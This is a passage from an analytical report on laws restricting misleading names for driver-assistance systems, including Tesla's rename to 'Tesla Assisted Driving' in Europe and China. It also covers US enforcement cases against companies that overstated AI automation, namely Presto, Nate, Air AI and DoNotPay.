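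Owners' beliefs are only part of the problem, since they also have to keep paying attention for months. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* describes two field studies of new users. In one, three groups drove Volvos with a Level 2 system called Pilot Assist for four weeks. All three were more distracted with the system on than when driving manually. Distraction grew over time in two groups and was severe throughout in the third.

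The other study followed 14 people who had never used partial automation as they drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. At the time, Autopilot checked for attention only through a sensor that detected force on the steering wheel. IIHS president David Harkey said that if a system trains drivers to think "paying attention means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds", they will do that (Teague, in *Drivers More Likely To Engage With Distractions While Using Hands-Free Driving Technologies*). Part of what these drivers learned through use was how to register as attentive.

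Professional safety drivers seem to learn more useful lessons. Mukherjee and colleagues cite interviews with 26 of them, who described braking early, taking over before trouble developed and sharing tips with colleagues. Their systems failed often enough for them to learn these habits.

As a product improves, the person supervising it gets less practice at stepping in. Someone who drives 1,000 miles a month with a system that needs help every 500 miles will see about two failures a month. If the system improves to needing help every 20,000 miles, the same driver will wait an average of 20 months for the next failure, and may well be looking elsewhere when it comes. The trip could still be safer overall because there are far fewer failures to miss, but a long period without one would not show that the driver was ready to take over.

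### What warnings correct

The British survey compared the name Full Self-Driving with and without the qualifier "(Supervised)", which Tesla added. With the qualifier, fewer people thought the driver did not need to pay attention (4% instead of 12%), could let go of the wheel (22% instead of 32%) or could use a hand-held phone (12% instead of 18%). These improvements support the DMV's decision to treat the new name as better than the old one.

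But 44% of respondents were wrong about the attention required under either name. The qualifier mostly moved people from "no attention" to "some attention", which meant being ready to take over in certain situations. This is roughly what a Level 3 car requires of the person in it. With the qualifier, only 36% knew that the driver must pay full attention, compared with 33% without it.

The survey is a limited test of the product's marketing. Every respondent answered about both names, so some may have noticed the extra word and adjusted their answers. Buyers also see advertisements, prices and warnings inside the car. Moss and colleagues caution that the answers they count as correct may not match the law.

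Longer warnings had mixed results in Singer and Jenness's experiment. All the training materials stated that the driver must pay attention, and nearly everyone remembered this. The materials also stated that the system did not respond to vehicles beside the car, but when asked about this after the drive, only 44% of the AutonoDrive group answered correctly, compared with 84% of the DriveAssist group. Tesla and other sellers can fairly claim that a clear warning teaches customers the basic rule, but the experiment gives less support to the claim that a warning cancels the effect of the enthusiastic marketing around it.

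Some drivers understand the warning and ignore it, so a clearer name would not change their behavior. Mukherjee and colleagues summarize interviews with 103 Tesla users, some of whom knowingly broke the rules for using the system. Many misunderstood the check for hands on the wheel or found it easy to get around.

Driver monitoring addresses both kinds of driver because it responds to their behavior. In the 2022 owner survey, most people who had received attention reminders said the reminders were helpful and made them feel safer. About 40% of Autopilot and Super Cruise users said the system had at some point switched off and would not restart, although some had confused a brief pause with a lockout. That frequency suggests that many drivers had ignored earlier warnings and that the system had detected their inattention.

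How well a car detects a distracted driver depends on what it measures. Super Cruise uses a camera to check where the driver is looking, and Tesla began using one for Autopilot in 2021. The month-long Tesla study tested the older method, so its results may understate how well newer cars detect a distracted driver.

The design of the steering may matter too. Montgomery, Cicchino and Calvanelli (2025) surveyed 1,260 owners of Tesla, General Motors, Ford and Nissan cars. The Ford and Nissan systems kept helping to center the car while the driver steered within the lane, whereas the other two stopped. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* presents shared steering as a possible way to keep drivers engaged. This is again a survey of owners who had chosen different cars, so it cannot establish that the steering caused any difference between the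 owners. But IIHS can check for shared steering on a test drive, and includes it in its safety ratings, without deciding what a name means to customers.

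## Laws on what a driver-assistance system may be called

Lawmakers can ban any misleading product name and leave an agency or court to settle each dispute, or they can publish a closed list of words reserved for vehicles that an authority has approved as self-driving. With a list, nobody has to prove that a customer misunderstood the name. Critics usually object that a seller can switch to an unlisted word that suggests the same thing. California and the United Nations chose general rules, while Britain and China combined a general rule with specific words.

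| Rule | Who must comply | What decides a borderline name | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, Vehicle Code section 24011.5 | Manufacturers and dealers | What a reasonable person would believe | Same as for any misleading vehicle advertisement, including loss of a state license |
| UN Regulation 171, applied in the EU | Manufacturers seeking approval | The approval authority's judgment | No approval for the system |
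| Britain, protected terms (from January 7, 2027) | Businesses promoting or supplying vehicles or vehicle equipment | Whether the word is on a list of eight, or easily mistaken for one | Unlimited fine, up to two years in prison, or an injunction |
| Britain, confusion offence (same date) | Businesses promoting any product or service to road users | Whether people are likely to think the car can drive itself | Same as above |
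| China, ministry rules of 2025 | Carmakers | A general ban on names that suggest autonomy, plus specific banned words | The ministry controls approval of driving-software upgrades |

### California's reasonable-person test

California's *Vehicle Code section 24011.5* covers "partial driving automation", SAE's name for Level 2. The section took effect at the start of 2023, according to a summary by the law firm Foley, *New California Law Regulating Semiautonomous Vehicles Effective on January 1, 2023*.

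When manufacturers and dealers deliver a car, or add a Level 2 feature through an update, they must give the owner a separate notice that names the feature and describes what it can and cannot do. They also must not name or market a feature with "language that implies or would otherwise lead a reasonable person to believe" that the car can work as an autonomous vehicle or that the feature has a function it lacks. Claiming that a highway system stops at red lights when it does not could therefore break the law, even if nobody mistook the car for a Level 3 vehicle.

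Owners receive the notice with the car, so it may help them drive more safely but comes too late to inform the purchase. The naming ban can protect buyers earlier, and lawmakers seem to have widened it as the bill progressed. In June 2022, the California Assembly Committee on Transportation's *SB 1398* (2022) described a ban on certain language in "written marketing materials". The final text covers names directly and omits "written", so it can also apply to a video.

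A violation of the newer statute counts as a misleading advertisement under section 11713, according to the bill text Motor1 quoted. The DMV could already use that section when it accused Tesla in 2022, so the newer statute does not let it impose a harsher punishment. The statute does define what makes a name misleading, so the DMV needs to show only that the name suggests a Level 3, 4 or 5 vehicle.

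The statute is still hard to apply to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". In the British survey of product names, 39% of respondents thought a driver using it only had to be ready to take over in certain situations, much as in a Level 3 car. That is arguably what the statute forbids sellers to suggest. But the statute does not set the share of customers who must be wrong before a name is illegal, and the DMV accepted this name.

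A general rule can forbid a name from the first day of sale, but it has no effect until someone enforces it. Tesla kept selling Autopilot in California for three years after the statute took effect, and stopped only after the DMV won a case it had begun under older provisions.

### UN Regulation 171

In Europe, an authority must approve a driver-assistance system before anyone can use it on the road, whereas American manufacturers certify their own cars and regulators check them afterward. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), sets the conditions for Level 2 systems, which it calls "driver control assistance systems". The EU is among those that apply UNECE's vehicle rules.

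Paragraph 5.6 requires manufacturers to publish free information about a system in language that a non-technical audience can understand. This material, including videos and websites, must not mislead customers about the system's capabilities, limits or level of automation. Since approval depends on meeting paragraphs 5 to 10, a misleading description could keep the product off the road, which would cost the carmaker more than most fines.

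The paragraph binds the manufacturer but not an independent dealer. A product name on a website is probably a description of the system, but a chief executive's social media post is much less clearly part of the "manufacturer's documentation". The regulation has no list of words and no test based on a reasonable customer, so each authority has to form its own view.

UNECE addressed marketing more directly in the introduction, which says companies should not promote these systems with terms that "national authorities" have deemed misleading. A finding in one country could therefore affect advertising elsewhere. But the sentence is advice and falls outside the paragraphs that govern approval. It also does not specify which bodies count as authorities or whether one country's finding binds the others.

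In July 2020, a Munich court ruled that Tesla's "Autopilot" branding was misleading, as Fortune (2020) reported. The ruling came from a trial court and was open to appeal, so it does not by itself settle German law on the word. In June 2025, France's consumer-protection authority ordered Tesla to stop misleading customers about its cars' ability to drive themselves. It gave the company four months to comply and threatened a fine of €50,000 for each day after that. Tesla kept using the name "Full Self-Driving" on its European websites until October 2026.

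UNECE also noted that drivers trust a system more as it performs better, until some confuse it with full automation. The original regulation required a warning after a driver's hands had been off the wheel for about five seconds, or up to ten if the driver was watching the road. Newer UN rules allow hands-free driving on motorways, according to ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules*.

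The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group, opposed the change. Its automation specialist, Frank Mütze, said the rules create "a grey zone" between assistance and automation. If he is right, a ban on misleading descriptions becomes harder to apply, because a name that exaggerated what an older system could do may seem accurate for a newer one that still needs constant supervision.

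### How "Full Self-Driving" became "Tesla Assisted Driving"

The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's system in April 2026 after more than 18 months of tests. It approved the product as "FSD Supervised", spelled out the full name, and told the public that "a vehicle with FSD Supervised is not self-driving". RDW explained that drivers may take their hands off the wheel but must be ready to take it back immediately, and that sensors check their eyes.

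RDW evidently did not consider the name a reason to refuse approval. But this is weak evidence of what paragraph 5.6 permits, because RDW relied on Article 39 of the EU's vehicle-approval rules. That article lets a member state make an exception for technology that has no harmonized rules yet, according to heise online's *Tesla's FSD approved in the Netherlands*.

An Article 39 approval is valid only in the country that grants it, unless other countries choose to recognize it. To cover the whole EU, it needs votes from at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. This requirement gave bargaining power to governments that disliked the product or its name.

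Germany's transport minister, Steffen Bilger, called the name of Tesla's driver-assistance system misleading. By October 7, 2026, he was backing fast approval across the EU and Tesla was offering to rename the system (Stan, *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software*, 2026). Schock (2026) reported in *Tesla nennt FSD in Europa jetzt „Assisted Driving“* that Tesla's European websites changed the name to "Tesla Assisted Driving" late the next day. The American site kept "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026).

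Finland approved the system on November 11 (Euronews' *Finland approves Tesla assisted driving ahead of EU vote* (2026)). On December 4, France's transport minister said that France would vote in favor too. France had been one of the most vocal critics, but mainly of the system's speed and its monitoring of drivers. Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026) reported that Tesla had also tightened the monitoring and lowered how far above the speed limit drivers could set the car, from 50% to 10%. The new name alone therefore doesn't explain France's support.

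The vote is due on December 15. If it fails, the approvals already granted by the Netherlands and nearly a dozen other countries become invalid.

Tesla defended the name for years in California but gave it up within days of a minister's complaint, probably because European governments had more leverage. They could keep a new product off most of the continent's roads by voting no, whereas California was threatening to interrupt existing sales, and only at the end of a long case.

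But this was a deal with one company. Nothing in the reports suggests that a regulator formally applied the UN rule on descriptions, so other carmakers have learned little about which names are acceptable. Ford obtained an Article 39 approval for BlueCruise, although about half of the people who gave an answer about that name in the British survey misjudged how much attention the driver must pay. Votes are also rare, and once a system has EU-wide approval, an authority that objects to a later advertisement has to rely on paragraph 5.6 or ordinary consumer law.

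### Britain's protected terms

In Britain, section 78 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* lets the government reserve words for vehicles it has authorized as self-driving. A business commits a criminal offence if it uses one of those words to promote or supply any other vehicle, provided that the message is directed at potential users of the vehicle and is likely to come to the attention of such users in Great Britain. The offence also covers equipment and software, so it can apply to a kit that a company sells to make an ordinary car "self-driving".

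The broader confusion offence in section 79 applies to any commercial message, whatever its wording, that is likely to confuse road users about whether an unauthorized vehicle can travel "autonomously, safely and legally". An insurance advertisement that showed such a car moving with nobody driving could break this rule.

The government proposed the list of words in June 2025 in CCAV's *Automated vehicles*, a consultation paper by its Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles. It received strong support and adopted the list on July 7, 2026. Morgan Lewis' *New Restrictions on Advertising Self-Driving Vehicles in the UK* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the eight terms:

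- "self-driving", "drive itself" and "driverless"
- "automated driving", "autonomous driving" and "drive autonomously"
- "automated" and "autonomous", but only when they describe the vehicle as a whole

The last restriction lets a carmaker keep calling a brake "autonomous emergency braking". The eight terms include their other grammatical forms, such as "these vehicles drive themselves", and any word that looks so similar to one of them that people would probably confuse the two.

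Both offences are due to take effect on January 7, 2027. The Department for Transport will be able to prosecute or ask a civil court for an injunction and a published correction. Directors and managers can be personally guilty if they agreed to the offence or their neglect led to it. Morgan Lewis adds that the same advertisement could break general consumer law, under which the Competition and Markets Authority can impose a penalty of up to 10% of a company's worldwide turnover without going to court first.

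### How the British list would treat Tesla's arguments

CCAV worked through several examples, and some closely resemble disputes that took years in California:

- **A qualifier.** A company calls its car "self-driving" and adds that it operates "under human supervision". This is an offence, because the qualifier does not cancel the protected term.
- **A promise about the future.** A company advertises "future self-driving capability, subject to regulatory approval". This is also an offence.
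- **A true statement.** A television advertisement for a car truthfully states that the company has applied for authorization to let it drive itself. This is still an offence, because viewers may remember only the association with self-driving. The same words in a press release about a car that is not yet on the market would be legal.
- **An unrelated meaning.** "Self-drive van for hire" is probably legal, since customers understand that they will be driving.

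"Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" would fail on the first example, regardless of how many buyers understood "Supervised". TechRadar's *Tesla's Full Self-Driving is dead in the UK and Europe* reports that Tesla's new name also applies in the UK, so the company appears to have removed the problem about three months before the law takes effect.

The second example resembles Tesla's defense of the word "capability" and its claim to buyers that their cars had all the hardware needed for full self-driving. The buyers' class action over that claim stalled because they could not show who had seen it. A British prosecutor would not have to show that any particular buyer saw or relied on it.

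A seller also cannot defend itself by proving that its car drives well. For the confusion offence, the Act requires courts to assume that an unauthorized vehicle cannot travel autonomously, safely and legally. Courts therefore avoid a dispute about capability that would require engineers and years of data. Even a company with an excellent system must apply for authorization before it can use the words.

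The restriction may be inconvenient, since the government does not expect the full authorization scheme until the second half of 2027. Until then, only vehicles on a list kept under a 2018 law qualify. The restriction seems reasonable even for a very good system, because drivers need to know whether they may stop watching the road, and they cannot infer that from a high success rate.

### Names the British list leaves out

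CCAV considered adding brand names such as Autopilot, ProPILOT, Pilot Assist and BlueCruise to the draft. It decided against this because regulators had looked into only some of them, and because a company might be able to use such a name without misleading anyone. These names fall under the confusion offence, which requires a court to consider the whole message. Deciding whether "Autopilot" is legal in Britain could therefore take as much evidence as it did in California.

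The confusion offence may also not cover a name that encourages drivers to think a few seconds on the phone is harmless, even though they know they must supervise the car. The word "supervised" seems to leave this mistake uncorrected. Under the Act, a car travels autonomously if its equipment controls it and no person is monitoring it in order to intervene immediately. A message could therefore be an offence if it gave drivers the impression that they need to take over only when the car asks, since this implies that the car can travel autonomously. A name could make brief phone use seem harmless without suggesting that the car travels autonomously.

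"Robotaxi" and "AI driver" are not on the list either. The government left both to the confusion offence and may add more terms later, according to a summary of the Transport Committee's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses* (2026). That offence may do little for passengers. In CCAV's view, a passenger is not a user of the vehicle, so a developer can invite the public to ride in a "self-driving trial" with a safety driver at the wheel. A court might see a citywide campaign differently, since many people who saw it would also own cars. But the law is aimed at drivers who stop watching the road and does not address customers who misunderstand what kind of ride they are buying.

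It also leaves out communications between developers and investors. A forecast on an earnings call would usually be legal, even if newspapers repeated it to car owners across the country. A chief executive's post to millions of followers is harder to classify. It can reach people who drive the company's cars, and the offences apply to messages sent from anywhere, but a prosecutor would have to show that the post was connected with promoting or supplying a product.

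### China's move from a general ban to specific words

In 2016, Chinese customers complained about the terms Tesla used for its driver-assistance system. One driver in Beijing crashed while using Autopilot and said Tesla had oversold it. Tesla then removed "autopilot" and a Chinese term for "self-driving" from its Chinese website (Fortune, 2016).

China's national rules, described in CCAV's consultation paper, came much later. In February 2025, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology prohibited carmakers from naming or marketing driver assistance in a way that suggested autonomous driving. On March 29, three students died when a Xiaomi SU7 crashed with its "Navigation on Autopilot" mode in use. On April 16, the ministry issued further guidance against advertising driver assistance with terms such as "autonomous driving", "smart driving" and "intelligent driving".

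CCAV cites the crash as an example of what driver confusion can lead to, but gives no evidence of what the driver believed or that a different name would have prevented the collision. The deaths do explain why the ministry acted so soon after its first rule.

The April wording went further than Britain's list, which does not protect "smart" or "intelligent". Neither word literally means that a car drives itself, but the ministry apparently concluded that carmakers could use them to give that impression. Under the April wording, a company may lose a truthful way to describe better software, since a Level 2 system can be more intelligent than its rivals and still need supervision.

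Carmakers responded quickly. Xiaomi renamed "Pilot Pro" as "Assisted Driving Pro" and replaced "autonomous driving" with "assisted driving" on its website. Other companies made similar changes, and their sales staff began to stress that the driver must supervise at all times.

Tesla changed the software's name in China in two steps. It dropped "FSD" about a month after releasing a limited version there, while regulators were paying closer attention to it (Electrek's *Tesla drops ‘FSD’ from name of its driver-assist tech in China*). By May 2026 it was using "Tesla Assisted Driving" (Electrek's *Tesla now calls FSD Tesla Assisted Driving in China*, 2026), the name it adopted in Europe five months later. On December 4, Tesla began sending the software to some more cars in China, Claims Journal reported.

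### Whether sellers will find another word

The objection to closed lists is valid because marketing can mislead without using a forbidden word. "FSD" does not resemble any of Britain's eight terms, although many customers know what the letters stand for. In 2020, AAA told Fortune that it was also concerned about names other than Tesla's, such as Volvo's Pilot Assist. Cadillac's Super Cruise would also be allowed under the British list, but 53% of its regular users in an IIHS survey said they were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving.

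A 2018 survey cited by CCAV suggests that some customers will overestimate a system however plainly the seller names or describes it. The survey asked 1,567 car owners in seven countries about a car marketed as capable of automatic steering, braking and acceleration. Eighteen percent of the British owners thought such a car would let them sit back and relax while it did the driving. Three safety organizations commissioned the survey, and their questions may have encouraged some of these answers.

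So far, the results have been better than the objection would suggest. When regulators pushed Tesla and Xiaomi to drop names, the companies chose plainer ones: "Traffic Aware Cruise Control" in North America, and "Assisted Driving Pro" and "Tesla Assisted Driving" elsewhere. But each time, a regulator was watching closely and could have objected to the replacement too, so these changes don't show what a company would do if a list were the only rule. China's ministry found it necessary to go beyond "autonomous driving", which suggests that a short list alone would not have been enough there.

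A new word is also less useful to the seller at first. In the British survey, about twice as many people answered "don't know" about BlueCruise as about Full Self-Driving. A name that few people recognize creates fewer false beliefs, and the company has to spend time and money giving it a meaning. During that time, officials can add the name to the list or bring a case under the general rule.

The same survey suggests that changing a system's name would have only a limited effect. Among people who gave an answer, BlueCruise did only slightly better than Full Self-Driving. A list might therefore correct some drivers' beliefs but leave many others confused, so it cannot replace cameras that check whether a driver is looking at the road.

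The better argument for a list is that it makes the clearest cases easy to decide. California needed a five-day hearing, expert witnesses and consumer surveys to establish that a system called "Full Self-Driving" did not fully drive the car. Under the British rule, an official could check the name against eight terms. Honest companies also benefit, because they know before a launch which words they cannot use and do not lose customers to a rival with a bolder name.

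Reserving "self-driving" also restricts developers very little, because they and regulators already agree on what the term means, as Smith found. The public uses it more loosely, but a legal rule can help to fix a word's meaning. CCAV compares it with "taxi", which British law already restricts in some circumstances to vehicles with a taxi license. Passengers can rely on that word even though most have never read the licensing rules.

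The British list would be harder to adopt in the United States. An American court would probably uphold a ban on calling a Level 2 system "driverless", since misleading commercial speech has no constitutional protection. The ban on truthfully advertising that a company has applied for authorization would be much more vulnerable to a constitutional challenge. California's reasonable-person test is slower, but it stays closer to the speech that a state may clearly prohibit. A US legislature could combine the two approaches by reserving a few words that are literally false for any Level 2 car and applying the general test to everything else.

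A list of restricted terms also needs a fair process for adding new ones. The Law Commissions, the official bodies that proposed Britain's offences, started with only the terms they thought most likely to mislead and recommended adding others if consumer research showed a problem. The British survey of names provides some initial evidence. It found that "Autopilot" misled 42% of people and "Full Self-Driving" misled 44%, but only "Full Self-Driving" contains a term on the list.

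## Enforcement against sellers of AI agents and automated services

The British and Chinese word lists apply to vehicles. When a company exaggerates what an AI agent can do on its own, US agencies have to use general laws against deception. The FTC protects customers and judges an advertisement by its net impression. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the sale of shares and other investments, protects the company's investors. Federal prosecutors can add criminal charges if they believe an executive lied.

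The agencies brought or finished four such cases in 2025. Presto Automation and Nate claimed to have automated work that people were doing out of sight. Air AI and DoNotPay sold software that, according to the FTC, could not do the human work it was supposed to replace. Presto, Air AI and DoNotPay settled, and the case against Nate's founder was still at an early stage in June 2026. By then, none of the four cases had produced a court ruling on how much human help a product can have and still be marketed as automated.

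### Presto's drive-through orders

Presto Voice takes orders at drive-through restaurants. In five registration statements filed between October 2022 and May 2023, Presto told investors that the product eliminated "human order taking".

SEC (2025) found that people were still taking customers' orders in Presto's system. The first version built on Presto's own technology could not process an order without a worker at another site, often in the Philippines or India. Software turned the customer's speech into text for the worker, who entered the order. The software then converted a confirmation into audio for the customer. Presto accepted the SEC's order without admitting or denying the findings.

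| Version of Presto Voice | Period | Orders that a remote worker had to enter |
|---|---|---|
| Another company's technology | From November 2021 | No figure in the SEC's order |
| Presto's original technology | From September 2022 | All |
| Presto's more advanced technology, at a few pilot sites | June to at least December 2023 | About 70% |

Presto also told investors that its "non-intervention" rate was above 95%. It counted interventions by restaurant staff but not by the remote workers. Suppose remote workers enter all of 100 orders and restaurant staff help with five. Presto's method gives a non-intervention rate of 95%. The unassisted completion rate, which counts only tasks finished correctly with no human act, is zero.

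Presto's measure had some use for restaurant owners, who want to know how often their staff must stop other work to take an order. For that purpose, a remote worker may be as good as software. Investors also need to know about the remote workers, because growth will be much more expensive for a company that pays someone to enter each order.

In October 2022, a Presto executive warned colleagues not to use "automation rate" with customers because the term implied that nobody was supervising. In January 2023, another executive objected that the company was giving investors a figure above 95% without disclosing that "AI is doing NONE of the work".

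Presto corrected its filings only after it learned of the SEC's investigation, and it needed three attempts. In October 2023, it disclosed that it used remote workers. In November, it said that more than 70% of orders needed them. In December, it explained that this figure came from the pilot sites and that workers handled every order at most other locations using its technology. It also put the average non-intervention rate at 85%, so most of its restaurants probably fell short of 95% by then, even under Presto's generous definition.

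The SEC had a different complaint about the earliest units. Until September 2022, they all ran on technology supplied by Hi Auto, but Presto described it to investors as "our technology". Presto reported that these units completed 95% to 99% of orders automatically. The SEC found that Presto had hidden whose technology achieved those rates and had not checked Hi Auto's data, though it did not find that the rates were wrong.

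The SEC relied mainly on section 17(a)(2) of the Securities Act in its case against Presto. That section bans obtaining money through untrue or misleading statements when selling securities. Negligence is enough to violate it, so the SEC did not have to prove that anyone meant to deceive. The SEC also found that Presto had no established process for checking the accuracy of its filings.

The D&O Diary reported that Presto had to stop violating these laws but paid no civil penalty. The SEC took into account the company's poor finances, its cooperation and its corrected disclosures. Two share sales during the period had raised about $65 million.

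Presto Voice remained on sale despite the case. *Presto Automation Transitions to Presto Phoenix* (Mira, 2025) reported that a group led by the investment firm Remus Capital had bought Presto's assets in December 2024 and that the business would keep selling the product under a new company name. Presto had also introduced a version called "Pure AI", which Verdict Foodservice described as working without remote staff. It tries to complete each order itself and transfers the ones it cannot handle to a restaurant employee. If that description is accurate, a non-intervention rate that counts only interventions by restaurant staff would no longer omit any human involvement in taking orders.

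### Nate's purchasing contractors

Nate offered an app that was supposed to complete purchases on any shopping website. A customer buying sneakers, for example, would tap "buy", and the app would select the size, enter the billing and shipping details and confirm the order. In a presentation to investors, Albert Saniger, Nate's founder and chief executive, described an assistant that could do this "without human intervention".

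The SEC's *Complaint* (2025) alleges that contractors, mainly in the Philippines, made the purchases by hand. In February 2020, a prospective investor asked Saniger how often the system failed and "a human needs to get involved". He answered that it succeeded 93% to 97% of the time, and more than 99% of the time for Nate's target customers and the websites they used most. According to the SEC, people were completing virtually all orders then. In June 2021, the month Nate closed a $34 million funding round, an employee confirmed to Saniger that the automation rate was "essentially zero".

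In his answer, Saniger asked the investor to consider "the automation piece only" and to assume that Nate's users represented the entire world. His lawyers could cite these conditions to argue that he was estimating what the software could achieve, not reporting how Nate handled real orders. But the investor had asked about the failure rate "today", and the SEC alleges that Nate had no working AI model for the app.

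Investors also tried the app. The SEC alleges that Saniger kept engineers on standby during demonstrations and gave them a list of "VIP" investors whose orders they should complete promptly. A purchase made by a contractor looks the same to the buyer as one made by software, so a successful test could not reveal the hidden labor. The useful evidence was on an internal dashboard that tracked automation, but the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* that Saniger restricted access to the dashboard and told employees that the data was a trade secret.

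Nate did automate a significant share of its orders from the fall of 2021, using bots that worked only on websites they had been specifically trained on. According to the government, this was the kind of automation Saniger had said Nate's technology surpassed. He had told investors in his first presentation that bots crash whenever a merchant adds a product.

After a news article in June 2022 questioned Nate's use of AI, the company failed to raise more money. It closed in January 2023, and investors lost nearly everything they had put in. They had bought more than $42 million of stock from Nate, and Saniger had sold another $3 million of his own shares to one of them.

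The SEC sued Saniger in April 2025 under the securities laws' fraud provisions. It wants him to give up his gains, pay a penalty and stop serving as an officer or director of public companies. Prosecutors charged him separately with securities fraud and wire fraud, each of which carries a maximum sentence of 20 years. He has pleaded not guilty, according to *The First Real Test* (2026), a review of these cases by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. The court had scheduled a status conference for November 5, 2026.

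Quinn Emanuel calls this the first case about AI disclosures to head toward trial instead of a settlement. A verdict could help establish what investors may infer from a claimed automation rate. It would help Nate's shoppers less, since they are not the alleged victims in either case. They generally received what they ordered, although some might have objected to contractors handling details they thought only software would process.

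### Air AI's replacement for sales staff

Air AI sold an agent, sometimes called Odin, that was supposed to talk by phone with a business's customers. The company advertised that the agent could talk for 10 to 40 minutes, act on its own in more than 5,000 applications, and do "the entire job of a full time agent" without training or management. On a slide in one marketing video, the company compared the agent with a human sales representative who takes vacations, burns out and needs a manager.

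The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgments, and Other Relief* (2025) describes a product that often could not place a call, schedule an appointment or record an email address. Customers had to write an answer in advance for every question a caller might ask. One customer spent months preparing an agent to describe floor plans for a building company. The agent read private parts of the script aloud, hung up on people and invented answers to questions he had not covered, so he never showed it to the company. Other customers paid for a package that was supposed to include the agent but never received access to it.

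The FTC's case against Air AI may be the first consumer-protection action over the marketing of an AI agent, according to DLA Piper's *FTC’s latest AI-washing case* (2025). But most of the legal claims concern money. Air AI sold an "Access Card" for $15,000 to $30,000 that bundled the agent with other software and business coaching. It also charged up to $100,000 for licenses to resell the agent. Its sales staff told buyers that they could earn back the price within months, and promised a refund if they did not.

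| Count | Legal basis | What Air AI allegedly misrepresented or failed to do | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | FTC Act, section 5 | Earnings | Access Card and license |
| 2 | FTC Act, section 5 | Refunds | Access Card and license |
| 3 | Telemarketing Sales Rule | Performance, refunds or earnings | Access Card |
| 4 | Business Opportunity Rule | Earnings and refunds, plus missing disclosure documents and unpaid refunds | License |

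The agent's performance appears only in the third count, as one of three alternatives. The FTC could have won that count by proving that the refund promises were false, without the court deciding whether the agent worked. No count directly challenges the agent's performance for license buyers, even though the agent was the license's main feature.

The FTC probably took this approach partly because it can check earnings and refunds against bank records and contracts. Proving that an agent performed badly requires tests, and the seller can blame the customer's setup. The two rules also helped the FTC seek money, because under a 2021 Supreme Court decision it cannot go straight to court for refunds when a company has broken only the general ban in section 5.

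Air AI's license contract promised refunds to customers who met certain conditions and were not satisfied "with the performance of their agent". Honoring that promise would have protected buyers from exaggerated claims, but the FTC alleges that Air AI rarely paid. In August 2024, one of its owners told several customers that the company was out of cash, and it kept selling licenses.

The FTC asked the court to approve a settlement with Air AI and its operators on March 24, 2026, in its *Unopposed Motion to Enter Into Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction* (2026). The proposed judgment is for $18 million, but the FTC agreed to suspend most of it because the defendants could not pay. They owe $50,000, less than 0.3% of the roughly $19 million the FTC says customers lost. The FTC put the largest individual losses at $100,000 in its complaint and $250,000 in its announcement of the suit.

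The settlement would ban Air AI and its owners from selling business opportunities and from misrepresenting any other product. It would also require them to have evidence for earnings claims. The FTC's summary includes no similar requirement for claims about what an agent can do. The owners could therefore sell another agent, and the FTC might have to prove afterward that they had misrepresented it.

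### DoNotPay's robot lawyer

DoNotPay sold subscriptions to a service it called "the world's first robot lawyer", at one point charging $36 every two months. It advertised that customers could sue anyone "at the press of a button" and that the service could produce an "ironclad" demand letter for breach of contract. Its website displayed a quotation, credited to the Los Angeles Times, that compared the product favorably with human lawyers. The quotation came from a high-school student's opinion piece on the newspaper's site for young people's work.

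According to the FTC's *Complaint*, the service collected very little of the information a lawyer would need. A person who wanted to sue over an assault could enter a short phrase about the incident. If they added questions or concerns at the end, the chatbot gave the same irrelevant reply whatever they wrote. The service then produced a half-page letter containing the phrase, a demand for money and a warning about the cost of losing in court. Another feature was supposed to check a business's website for hundreds of legal violations using only the owner's email address, but could not.

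The FTC's case against DoNotPay rests partly on the company's lack of testing and review. DoNotPay had not tested whether its legal features worked like a human lawyer, and its employees had not checked the quality of most of the documents and advice. It had no lawyers on staff and had hired none to do the checking. The FTC accused the company of making performance claims that were false or that it could not substantiate. To prove that a claim was unsubstantiated, the FTC does not have to measure how often the product fails, because it can win by showing that the seller had no good evidence when it made the claim.

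The FTC's final *Decision and Order* of January 2025 builds on that theory. It bars DoNotPay from advertising that its service works like a human lawyer, or performs any professional service as a professional would, unless the company has reliable evidence. Qualified people must have produced and evaluated that evidence objectively, using methods their profession accepts. The order's definition of professional services includes accounting, computer services, translation and scientific research, so it covers much of the work that sellers of AI agents now advertise.

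DoNotPay also had to pay $193,000 and notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. The order lasts 20 years and binds only DoNotPay, which neither admitted nor denied the allegations. Its standard for evidence would still be sensible for other companies that compare an agent with a professional. A seller can meet it by running a fair test before launch, which is much cheaper than defending a lawsuit.

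DoNotPay had also given the State Bar of California, which oversees the state's lawyers, assurances that conflicted with its advertising. In November 2021, the Bar began investigating whether the company was practicing law without a license. Two months later, DoNotPay's chief executive promised to stop calling the service "the world's first robot lawyer." In June 2023, the company told the Bar that it had removed the phrase from its website and related social media. The FTC found the phrase on DoNotPay's TikTok account that August and on its app-store pages in November.

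### How these cases differ from the Tesla cases

Like Tesla, DoNotPay told a regulator one thing and customers another, Tesla in its letters to California's DMV and DoNotPay in its promises to the Bar. But Tesla's letters also concerned a legal classification, and Presto, Nate and Air AI had no autonomy class to claim or avoid.

Unlike Tesla, Presto made its ambitious claims in SEC filings. Regulators could compare Tesla's letters with its website, but investigators needed internal messages and records to learn how Presto and Nate really worked. Nate's concealment had lasted for years before a journalist questioned it.

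The facts were also easier to judge once investigators had them. A car's SAE level depends partly on design intent, but an automation rate depends only on how orders were completed, so it was zero if workers entered every order, whatever the company intended.

The cases also differ in who does the work the software cannot do. Tesla drivers do it themselves, and they risk a fatal crash if they do not realize this. Presto and Nate hired people to do it, which protected users from many of the software's failures but gave investors a false idea of the business. Air AI's customers did more of it themselves by writing scripts and fixing errors, so the exaggerated claims harmed them directly.

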